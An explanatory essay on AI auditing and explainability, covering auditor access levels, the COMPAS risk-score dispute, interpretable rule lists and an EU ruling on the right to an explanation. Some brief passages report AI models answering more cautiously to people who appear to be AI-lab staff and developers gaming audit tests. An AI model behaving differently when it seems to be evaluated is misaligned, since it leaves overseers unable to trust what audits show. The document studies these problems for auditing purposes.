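# Explainability and the black-box problem in AI auditing

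## What AI auditors can see and what an explanation adds

An AI audit is a structured evaluation of an AI system against stated claims, requirements or risks. A city may want to know whether a hiring tool favours men, or a hospital whether a diagnostic program works on its patients. Explainability research tries to give people a readable account of why a system produced a given output. Auditing and explainability research both deal with the black-box problem, which is that a system can give right answers for reasons nobody would accept, and an auditor who sees only the answers may be unable to tell.

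Writers disagree about what an AI audit covers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) includes the system, its development and its behaviour, all judged against criteria set beforehand. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) takes a similarly broad definition from a recent MIT Press book. *Opening AI's black box* (Scheffler, 2026) quotes a narrower one from Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, who defines an audit as probing a system without direct access to its internals. The narrow definition fits the work of outsiders who have only ever had the outputs, but the broad one suits explanation methods better because several of them need access to the internals.

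What an auditor can see also depends on their relationship to the organisation. Cen and Alur distinguish between internal auditors, who belong to the organisation, external auditors, whom it hires, and third parties it has not hired, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. Third parties sometimes audit an organisation without telling it, in which case they see only what any customer could see.

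### Secrecy and complexity

A black box is a system whose outputs people can observe but whose reasons they cannot read. Sometimes this is only because the owner keeps the reasons secret. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. As Cen and Alur recount, the company's own data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. A five-to-one weighting is easy to understand, so outsiders only needed Facebook to disclose it. The law often lets companies withhold such information. California's privacy act, for example, states that its risk assessment provisions do not require a business to reveal trade secrets.

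Complexity is a different obstacle, and a look inside a neural network shows why disclosure does not remove it. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its inputs are numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in a picture. A neuron takes some of these numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and puts the sum through a simple function. One common function replaces negative sums by zero, so that a neuron with two inputs computes

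a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

A neuron with inputs of 2 and 1, weights of 0.5 and −0.3 and a constant of zero produces a result of 0.7, called its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers. Each layer's activations are the inputs to the next, and the last layer produces the output, such as a score for "horse".

A gradient is the rate at which one number in the chain changes when another changes slightly. In the example, raising the first input by 0.01 raises the activation by 0.005, so the gradient with respect to that input is 0.5. Training uses the gradients of the error with respect to the weights. The software shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many examples. Explanation methods more often use the gradient of an output with respect to the inputs.

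No programmer chose the individual weights, and none of them is labeled. If a developer publishes them all, an outsider can recompute every activation exactly but may still be unable to explain in words why the score for "horse" was high. Partial disclosure has a similar limit. When the social media platform X released the architecture of its recommendation system (the components and their connections, without the weights), the public learned that about half of the posts shown to a user came from accounts the user followed. Cen and Alur consider this a real insight, but they add that two systems with the same architecture can behave very differently.

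Many commercial systems are both secret and complex, and disclosure solves only the secrecy. Documents can overwhelm an auditor just as numbers can. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents is as stuck as one with none, and that auditors first need access to people.

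### Levels of access and the tests they permit

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditors' access into levels, whose names come mostly from software and security testing. The levels and their tests are as follows.

| Access | What the auditor can use | Tests it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries and the resulting outputs | Test sets; attacks written by hand; attacks developed on another model; automated search without gradients |
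| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind a language model's choice of words | All black-box tests; depending on the information, attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the internals, but no copy of the weights | All of the above; gradient-based attacks; attacks on internal activations; study of internal mechanisms; fine-tuning |
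| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, without restriction | The same tests as de facto white-box, with freedom to copy the model |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, deployment details, the developer's own test results | Review of methods and data; tests aimed at gaps in the developer's own |

An attack here is an input designed to make the system fail. Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples. Auditors use it to check whether a harmful ability that the developer tried to remove remains dormant in the model.

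Outside-the-box access is separate from the other kinds of access and does not include them. An auditor who has all of a model's weights but not its training data cannot check that data for abusive images or a skewed sample of people, and having only the data does not let an auditor run the model. Definitions also differ. Cen and Alur include source code and the training procedure in white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues count them as outside-the-box access.

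De facto white-box access is meant to address developers' main objection, that auditors might leak the model. The auditor runs computations on the developer's servers and receives the results, while the weights stay on those servers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that designing such an interface remains an open research problem, since some results, such as the products of weights and activations, could let an outsider reconstruct the weights. As an alternative, they suggest that auditors work in a guarded room at the developer's premises. They cite the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person.

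### The case against querying alone

Casper and colleagues compare a black-box audit to judging software without reading or modifying its source code. Part of their argument is that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Even a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, a number with 237 digits. Auditors therefore pick inputs by rules of thumb about what might go wrong, and they tend to miss failures such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that someone planted in training).

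An AI product also often consists of several programs run in sequence. If a chatbot declines a request, the refusal may come from the language model or from a separate filter on its output, and an auditor who sees only the refusal cannot examine the two separately. The causes of a system's behavior are even harder to identify. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the flaw. When an auditor finds a failure by querying the system, the main remedy available from querying alone is more training on the failing examples, which may not correct the underlying fault.

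Query-only access also limits explanations, because a method can only change the input and observe how the output changes. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which such methods failed to identify which input features caused the output, and others in which an adversary could exploit them to produce misleading explanations for harmful decisions. They also cite evidence that asking a language model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem, because its justifications tend not to match its actual reasoning. These explanations lack faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed.

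Their example is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to the user's views. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot answers differently once a user has mentioned being conservative or liberal. With black-box access, the auditor can hold many conversations with the chatbot as each kind of user and compare the replies. This may reveal pandering, but finding none says little about conversations the auditor didn't test, since no finite number of queries can guarantee good behaviour without further assumptions. With white-box access, the auditor can also record the model's activations during these conversations and train a classifier, a small separate program, to predict the user's politics from them. If every such classifier fails, the model apparently holds no information about the user's politics and so can hardly pander to them.

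The logic is sound, but the favourable result, in which a classifier finds no trace of the user's politics, seems unlikely for a capable chatbot. Any model that can answer the question "what did I say my politics were?" must have that information somewhere in its activations, and a decent classifier will probably find it. The auditor then knows only that the model could pander and still has to establish whether it does. A failed classifier is also ambiguous, since a better one might have succeeded. Casper and colleagues call these methods imperfect and still under research. The example does show that internal access can provide evidence of absence, which auditors cannot get from querying alone.

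### The case for querying first

Cen and Alur start from another difficulty, which computer scientists call underspecification or model multiplicity. The same training data, training procedure or model skeleton can produce many different models, depending on the settings and the random starting weights. These models may differ in accuracy, fairness or robustness, so an auditor who has studied only the data or the code cannot say with confidence how the finished system will behave. For that, the auditor needs access to the trained model. The weakest form is black-box access, the ability to send the model queries, and Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should have at least this.

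Querying an AI system exposes no trade secrets, costs comparatively little, and lets an auditor test situations that have not yet arisen. The same procedure works on the next version of the system, whatever its architecture. Cen and Alur write that the results of querying are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice, whereas human recruiters can, during an audit, misreport whom they would hire.

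"Faithful" here refers to the system's behaviour, not its reasons, and even so the guarantee is too strong. It holds if the system tested is the one in use and behaves the same way in both settings. Krywko reports an August 2026 finding from Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, whose researchers gave leading language models the same tasks while varying the identity they presented. The effects were small on average, but the models' answers tended to be more cautious with people who appeared to work at AI laboratories. Cen and Alur themselves list companies passing an audit without meeting its purpose as an open problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the gravest risks arise while a company is still using a model internally, long before outside testers receive the final version.

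Where Cen and Alur are most persuasive is on matching the evidence to the claim. They write a requirement as a function g of the system f, and the system complies when g(f) ≤ 0. Suppose a rule allows a hiring tool's selection rates for two groups to differ by no more than 5 percentage points. Then

g(f) = |rate for group 1 − rate for group 2| − 0.05.

Suppose the auditor runs applications through the tool and finds rates of 30% and 24%, a gap one point over the limit. With 200 applicants in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 points, so chance could easily account for the excess. With 20,000 in each group, the standard error falls to about 0.44 points, and the auditor can reject the presumption that the tool complies at the usual 5% level. The auditor never needs the model's weights or gradients. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of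 automated hiring tools, concerns such outcomes, and Cen and Alur doubt that it requires more than black-box access.

If the auditor must presume compliance until the evidence overturns it, a company gains by handing over as little as possible. Presuming non-compliance instead would give the company a reason to open its files.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur concede that black-box audits are not enough in every context, because they do not reveal developers' intentions, may miss an unreasonable decision in a specific case, and do not necessarily show how to repair a fault. On repair, they cite Casper and colleagues with approval. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks compare well with white-box ones, particularly against language models, where prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks. They also admit that nobody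 yet knows how to scale a thorough analysis of mechanisms to large models, and they call white-box and outside-the-box access necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit.

The remaining disagreement is about how much access an audit should start with. Cen and Alur begin with queries and add access when the claim being tested requires it, partly because a procedure that must cover many systems cannot be tailored to each one. Casper and colleagues fear that black-box audits will become the norm and give the public false confidence. Diakopoulos sides with neither and would match access to the scope of the audit. That seems right, and it affects what explanations can add. Queries can test a claim about selection rates, because it concerns outcomes. But whether a system reached its decisions for acceptable reasons depends on its computation, which no number of inputs and outputs can settle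 without further assumptions.

### Local and global explanations

Most methods that try to fill this gap are post hoc, meaning that a procedure separate from the model computes the explanation after training. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as the refusal of one applicant's loan. A global explanation describes what the model has learned in general, for instance that it relies heavily on postcodes. Someone contesting a decision wants a local explanation, and European law may give them a right to one. An auditor who must approve or reject a whole system needs a global explanation, or enough local ones to show a pattern.

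The most common local explanation is an attribution map, which scores each input feature's contribution to one output. For images, the map is usually a heatmap laid over the picture. Four methods appear often in the literature, and they differ in the access they need.

- LIME makes many altered copies of one input, queries the model on each, and fits a simple weighted formula to the answers; it needs only black-box access.
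- SHAP gives each feature its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that averages how much the output changes when the feature joins each possible combination of the others; its general version needs only queries and some background data, though faster versions use the model's internals.
- Integrated Gradients follows a straight path from a neutral input, such as an all-black picture, to the real one, averages the gradients along the way and multiplies each average by the change in that feature; it needs gradients, hence white-box access or something close to it.
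- Grad-CAM, made for image networks, takes the channels of a late layer (a channel is the output of one learned filter at every position in the picture), weights each by the average gradient of the chosen score, and adds them into a coarse heatmap; it needs that layer's activations and gradients.

LIME and the general version of SHAP alter inputs and observe outputs, so Casper and colleagues' warning about such methods applies to them. An altered input, such as a photograph with grey patches, may also be unlike the training data, and the model's output for it may reveal little about how the model treats ordinary photographs. Gradients have the advantage of coming from the model's own computation, but the resulting map may still be unfaithful or hard to read.

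Each of these methods gives an auditor a lead to investigate. If a heatmap highlights a corner of the picture instead of the animal in the middle, the auditor can test that corner by covering it and running the model again. But the heatmap doesn't identify what the model responded to there. It might be a logo, a texture or the edge of a frame, and the auditor has to work out which.

### The access auditors have in 2026

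In early 2024 Casper and colleagues knew of no industry-backed outside audit of a leading model that had gone beyond queries and limited documentation. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model through an interface or by further technical means, including source code. In Illinois, SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware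 and office space, and Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, but customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. They may receive model checkpoints (saved versions from training), source code and training data, according to a company statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that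 it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Goodfire is the only one of the four whose stated task is to analyze model internals, and under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

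## The COMPAS risk score: auditing a formula that outsiders could not read

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a set of scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. The American company Northpointe, now called equivant, developed it to help courts decide on pretrial release, sentencing and parole (Rodà, 2025). The main score predicts whether a person will commit a new misdemeanor or felony within two years. It runs from 1 to 10, and the company labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Another score covers only violent offences.

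COMPAS has 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, and officials take the other answers from criminal records. When reporters from ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated COMPAS in 2016, Northpointe told them the basics of the formula, such as its use of education and employment. The company did not give them the calculations, which it called proprietary.

The COMPAS formula is apparently not complicated. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin examined Northpointe's documentation and concluded in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people could understand the formula if the company published it. COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret, so the disputes about it show how secrecy alone can affect an audit.

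### ProPublica's audit

ProPublica chose Broward County, Florida, partly because the state has strong open-records laws. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the sheriff's office supplied data on all 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014, and the reporters kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. They counted a person as a recidivist if a new offence, other than a traffic ticket or missed court hearing, led to a jail booking within two years.

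ProPublica had less than black-box access. It had the scores of real defendants, but it could not enter an invented defendant into the software, change the person's age or job, and see how that affected the score.

For its best-known result, ProPublica treated every medium or high score as a prediction of recidivism and checked the predictions against the records of 7,214 defendants. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who had a medium or high score, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who had a low score.

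| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% (1,901 of 3,696) | 39% (966 of 2,454) |
| False positive rate | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score. White defendants who reoffended were much more likely than black ones to have a low score.

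Differences in age or criminal record might explain this, so ProPublica also fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 defendants. It models p, the probability of a medium or high score, as

log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.526 + 0.477 × black + 1.308 × under 25 − 1.356 × over 45 + 0.269 × priors + …

"Black", "under 25" and "over 45" are 1 if the description fits and 0 if it doesn't. The remaining terms cover sex, other racial groups, the degree of the charge and whether the person reoffended. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge and no prior or later offences, only the constant remains, and p is 17.9%. For an otherwise identical black man, p is 25.9%, which is 45% higher. ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after these adjustments. Strictly, that figure applies to the man in this example, and the percentage increase is smaller for people who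 were already likely to score high.

### Why both sides could be right about the error rates

Northpointe rejected the charge of bias. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* introduces Northpointe's argument that COMPAS had "accuracy equity and predictive parity". Predictive parity means that people flagged as risky reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. If that holds at every level of the score, the score is calibrated across groups, and a judge can read a 7 the same way for everyone. ProPublica's own figures are close to parity: 63% of the black defendants flagged as risky reoffended, compared with 59% of the white defendants. The score also ranked pairs of defendants by risk about equally well in both groups, with 62.3% of pairs ranked correctly for black defendants and 62.5% for white defendants.

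A score can have perfect predictive parity and still make very different errors for different groups. Suppose each person in two groups of 1,000 receives either a high or a low score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, reoffended | 300 | 150 |
| High score, did not reoffend | 200 | 100 |
| Low score, reoffended | 100 | 150 |
| Low score, did not reoffend | 400 | 600 |
| Reoffended, among high scores | 300 of 500 = 60% | 150 of 250 = 60% |
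| Reoffended, among low scores | 100 of 500 = 20% | 150 of 750 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 600 = 33% | 100 of 700 = 14% |
| False negative rate | 100 of 400 = 25% | 150 of 300 = 50% |

A high score means a 60% risk in both groups and a low score means 20%. But 40% of group A reoffend and only 30% of group B, so more people in group A get high scores, including more who turn out to be harmless. The general relation is

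false positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − false negative rate),

where b is the base rate (the share of the group who reoffend) and v is the share who reoffend among those with a high score. If two groups have different base rates, then v, the false positive rate and the false negative rate cannot all be equal across them unless prediction is perfect or the score flags nobody who reoffends. In the Broward data b / (1 − b) is 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white ones. A score with equal v and equal false negative rates would therefore still have had a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

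Which kind of equality matters more depends on who is asking. A judge needs a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, but someone jailed because of a false positive has reason to care how often that happens to people like them. Publishing the formula would not have settled the disagreement, since both sides could do their calculations without it.

The base rates are less reliable than the arithmetic. They come from arrests, and ProPublica cites Canadian researchers who suspect that bias in the justice system may distort the measurement of true recidivism. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also reports an important error in ProPublica's two-year recidivism datasets, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The data nonetheless became a standard test set for research on fair algorithms, a use that Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) warn against in *It's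 COMPASlicated*. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder on the US courts' website, concludes that ProPublica's statistics were faulty and that it therefore had no evidence of racial bias.

### Reconstructing the formula from outside

The formula's secrecy mattered more for the regression, because ProPublica used the regression to identify what influenced the scores and had to guess how the formula treated age. ProPublica sorted defendants into three age groups, which assumed that COMPAS treats a man of 25 the same as a man of 44.

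In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tested that assumption. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the raw violence score, which the software converts to a 1-to-10 scale, as a weighted sum. Being older and having a later first arrest lower the score, while a history of violence, a history of noncompliance and problems with work or education raise it. So a person whose first arrest is the current one and who has the minimum on every other factor should have the lowest possible raw score for their age. If Broward County has such a person for most ages, the lower edge of a plot of raw scores against age shows how age contributes to the score, even though outsiders cannot see most of the questionnaire answers.

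The lower edge of the scores was bent, whereas a straight one would have confirmed the guide's formula. For the general score, the edge fell by about 0.056 points per year of age up to 33, by 0.033 up to 50, and by 0.021 after that. The bend was sharper for the violence score, whose edge fell almost eight times as fast before 22 as after 48. On this fit, the edge for the general score fell by 0.83 points between 25 and 44, two ages that ProPublica's regression treated as the same. Race correlates with age in the Broward data. If the black defendants in an age group were younger on average, a formula that used only age would give them higher scores, and the regression would attribute the difference to race.

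Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the estimated contribution of age and tried to predict the rest of each score, with and without race as an input. Adding race to a linear model reduced the typical error only from 0.573 to 0.562, and it improved more flexible methods about as little. The researchers hypothesised that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are accounted for.

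That improvement could still reflect a meaningful racial gap in scores. If half the defendants were black and race were unrelated to the other inputs, the gap would average about 0.2 points, the same difference that four years of age makes for a young adult. Rudin and colleagues also did not have the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, which could easily produce such a gap. Their analysis seriously weakens ProPublica's evidence about race, but it does not show that the formula is neutral.

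They also found surprisingly little connection between the scores and criminal history. One person with 22 arrests and 40 charges had the lowest possible violence score. The score might have come from a typing error or from the formula itself, and no outsider could check which.

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza answered for the company. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote them as calling the guide's formula a "clearly informal description" for practitioners and saying that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that COMPAS transforms age, as they had conjectured, and pointed out that the informal description was an equation. Jackson and Mendoza also objected that the comparisons without age still included age at first arrest. Rudin and colleagues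 replied that they had found no dependence on that variable.

In a more damaging correction, the company pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had guessed wrongly and counted charges. When they redid the plot with arrests, the link to criminal history was somewhat clearer, so the wrong input may have caused part of their surprising result. ProPublica, whose analysis they had criticized, had earlier made a wrong guess about age. Both teams could have avoided their mistakes if they had been able to read the formula.

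The company responded to the charge of secrecy by saying that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. Rudin and colleagues replied that defendants do not have this access. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider COMPAS at sentencing if they observe certain cautions, and equivant's *Risk/Needs Assessments* quotes this ruling in the product's defence. One of the cautions is a written notice in the presentence report that the company has withheld how it weighs the factors. By 2020, according to Rudin and colleagues, the company was trying to make its model public under a patent.

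### The case for models that people can read

Rudin concludes from cases like this that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model would do as well. In her view, a post hoc explanation, by which she means a second, simpler model that imitates the first, is no substitute. Nobody would need the original if the imitation matched it on every input, but if it matches on only 90% of inputs, one explanation in ten is wrong and the reader cannot tell which. Even an imitation with the right outputs can give the wrong reasons. For example, if a model predicts arrest from age and criminal record, its imitation might reproduce the predictions from race, because race correlates with both. Rudin thinks ProPublica's regression did roughly this.

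She also has practical objections to black boxes in court. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot sensibly adjust for it. She worries about typing errors too. If a score needs 130 entries and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. But *Official Response to Science Advances*, which the company behind COMPAS, equivant, wrote about a different paper, states that most of the 137 items concern a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk scores. Rudin and colleagues later put the number of inputs to the violence score at no more than 26. With 26 entries the chance of an error is 23%, which is still high for a score that may affect whether someone goes to jail.

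Rudin's main argument works well against imitations, but not all explanations are imitations. If she is right that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, then saying so describes the model faithfully but incompletely, since nobody could calculate a score from it. An attribution map is also a partial claim about the model, in this case about which inputs mattered, and auditors have to test each attribution method to see whether its claims are true.

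Her alternative depends on finding a readable model that predicts equally well. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper Rudin co-wrote, present a program called CORELS that searches for one. It looks for the list of if-then rules with the smallest value of

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules.

With λ set to 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point to earn its place. CORELS builds lists one rule at a time. For each unfinished list it calculates a limit on how good any completed version could be, and it discards the list if it has already found something better. Once it has examined or discarded every candidate, the best remaining list is provably the best available on the training data, given the conditions that the rules may use. On ProPublica's data the program produced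 this list:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

In tests on defendants held back from training, CORELS's lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. The results varied by almost two percentage points from one test to another, so the half-point difference is not meaningful. Neither result is impressive, since predicting that no one would reoffend would have been right for 55% of the people in ProPublica's error-rate analysis.

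The rule list lets a 19-year-old man see that his age and sex alone led to the prediction, and his lawyer can argue that this is unacceptable. But being readable does not make it fair, as Angelino and colleagues found higher false positive rates for black people with both the rule list and COMPAS. Rudin, Wang and Coker found that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. They do not recommend the rule list for use. The rule list also gives only a yes or a no, whereas COMPAS has ten grades, and a judge may want to distinguish a moderate risk from a severe one.

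### Tables, images and text

Rudin's claim that readable models lose little accuracy is strongest for tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. Angelino and colleagues' readable models matched the accuracy of random forests, a standard black-box method, on recidivism data and on New York police records of people stopped and searched for weapons. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, Rudin found that the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped more than switching algorithms, because it exposed errors in the data that her team could correct.

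In a blog post with the same title as her paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Rudin summarises why she expects readable models to exist. When the data allow many different models of about the same accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set, at least one is often readable. There may be exceptions, so someone has to check each case. Rudin proposes that governments either ban black boxes from high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. An auditor can make that comparison without seeing the formula. Past scores, outcomes and a few facts about each defendant were enough to compare COMPAS with three rules.

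Images are harder because their columns are pixels. A rule such as "if pixel 4,012 is bright, predict a horse" is readable but useless, since the horse may stand further to the left in the next photograph. The system must turn pixels into features such as legs and manes. In modern systems a neural network learns to do this in training, and nobody can read that part. Rudin accepts that deep learning performs much better on images and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but argues that designers can still build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. One possibility is case-based reasoning, in which a program shows similar past examples to support its answer. This helps only up to a point if a neural network also determines what counts as similar, because the user sees the matching example without learning what made it match.

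Text raises the same problem, since a word's meaning depends on the words around it. A chatbot must also write whole paragraphs, which no short list of rules could do. Rudin's paper is older than the language models now in wide use, and we can infer very little about them from a result about a table with a few columns.

Rudin herself leaves some room for post hoc explanation with images. She describes a neural network for x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on some of the images, which indicated the type of x-ray machine and had nothing to do with the patient's body. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed this.

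## A refused phone contract: what the law requires to be explained

Defendants scored by COMPAS could not find out how the formula weighed their answers. A customer in Austria faced similar secrecy about a credit score, and her complaint led to a European ruling on what companies must tell people about automated decisions.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment of 27 February in case C-203/22, concerns a woman identified as CK. A mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment that had found her finances insufficient, made by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a company that rates people's creditworthiness.

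### Five years of asking

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. The Federal Administrative Court ruled against D&B in October 2019. D&B had told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the court found that she could not understand from this how her score had come about.

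That decision was final, yet CK still received nothing. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that D&B had already said enough, although the company had added no information since losing. CK then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court, which asked an expert what a sufficient answer would contain. The expert listed CK's own data, the formula, the value of each factor in her case, and the intervals within which the score treats different data as the same (such as whether a 30-year-old counts the same as a 35-year-old). The expert said D&B should also give CK a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the other information.

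The Vienna court had good reason to want a check. The information D&B had sent CK, including a score, showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. D&B may therefore have explained a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal, which would make its explanation unfaithful. CK could suspect this only because the two results contradicted each other.

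The phone operator, not D&B, turned CK down, which was a legal obstacle because the right to contest an automated decision covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court of Justice removed this obstacle in its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone. A scoring company therefore cannot avoid the duty to explain by leaving the refusal to its client.

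### What the Court required

The Court of Justice began with the word "meaningful", whose sense varies between the law's official languages. The Dutch word means "useful", the Romanian "relevant" and the Spanish "significant", while the English and German words can also imply that a reader understands the information. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them.

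The Court then reasoned that people need this information to use their rights under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, which allows a person subject to an automated decision to demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Nobody can do this effectively without knowing the reasons for the decision. The Court therefore found a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result in the person's own case. The controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly.

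A complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because the recipient would not understand it. The controller does not have to disclose the whole algorithm, but it cannot refuse to explain a decision because the calculation is complex. The person must at least be able to understand which of their data the company used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the person must understand which data the company used and how.

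The Court objected to a *complex* formula, but some models are short and simple enough for people to read, like the list of four rules that CORELS produced from the COMPAS data. A lender that used such a list could probably satisfy the Court by sending it to the applicant with a note of which rule applied. Companies with more complicated models need another way to explain them. The Court suggested describing how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result, which it said the Vienna court could accept as sufficiently transparent.

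The Court ruled that a controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a provision because a member state cannot fix the outcome of the weighing in advance. The Wisconsin ruling on COMPAS, by contrast, had let the tool's weights stay secret.

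The Court of Justice only interprets the law in such cases, so the dispute went back to the court in Vienna. But the Court of Justice did tell D&B that if the real assessment differed from the one the company had described to CK, she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how it had reached the real one.

### One score, two explanations

The judgment does not name any technical method. An invented credit score can illustrate the explanations that the methods would give an applicant like CK. The score is based on two possible faults (a short address history and a low income), and an applicant needs at least 50 points.

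| Applicant | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fault (the baseline) | 60 | Accepted |
| Short address history only | 50 | Accepted |
| Low income only | 55 | Accepted |
| Both faults | 30 | Refused |

The applicant has both faults and a score of 30 points. An attribution method has to divide the 30 points she lost between her address and her income. This is difficult because the number of points each fault takes off depends on whether the other is present. A short address history lowers the score by 10 points on its own but by 25 when income is also low.

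SHAP, introduced earlier, divides the loss using Shapley values. For n features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S take the applicant's values and the rest stay at the baseline. The factor with the factorials is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. In plainer terms, one adds the applicant's features to the baseline one at a time, notes how much each moves the score, and averages over all orders.

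With two features there are only two orders:

- address first: the address moves the score from 60 to 50 (−10), then income moves it from 50 to 30 (−20);
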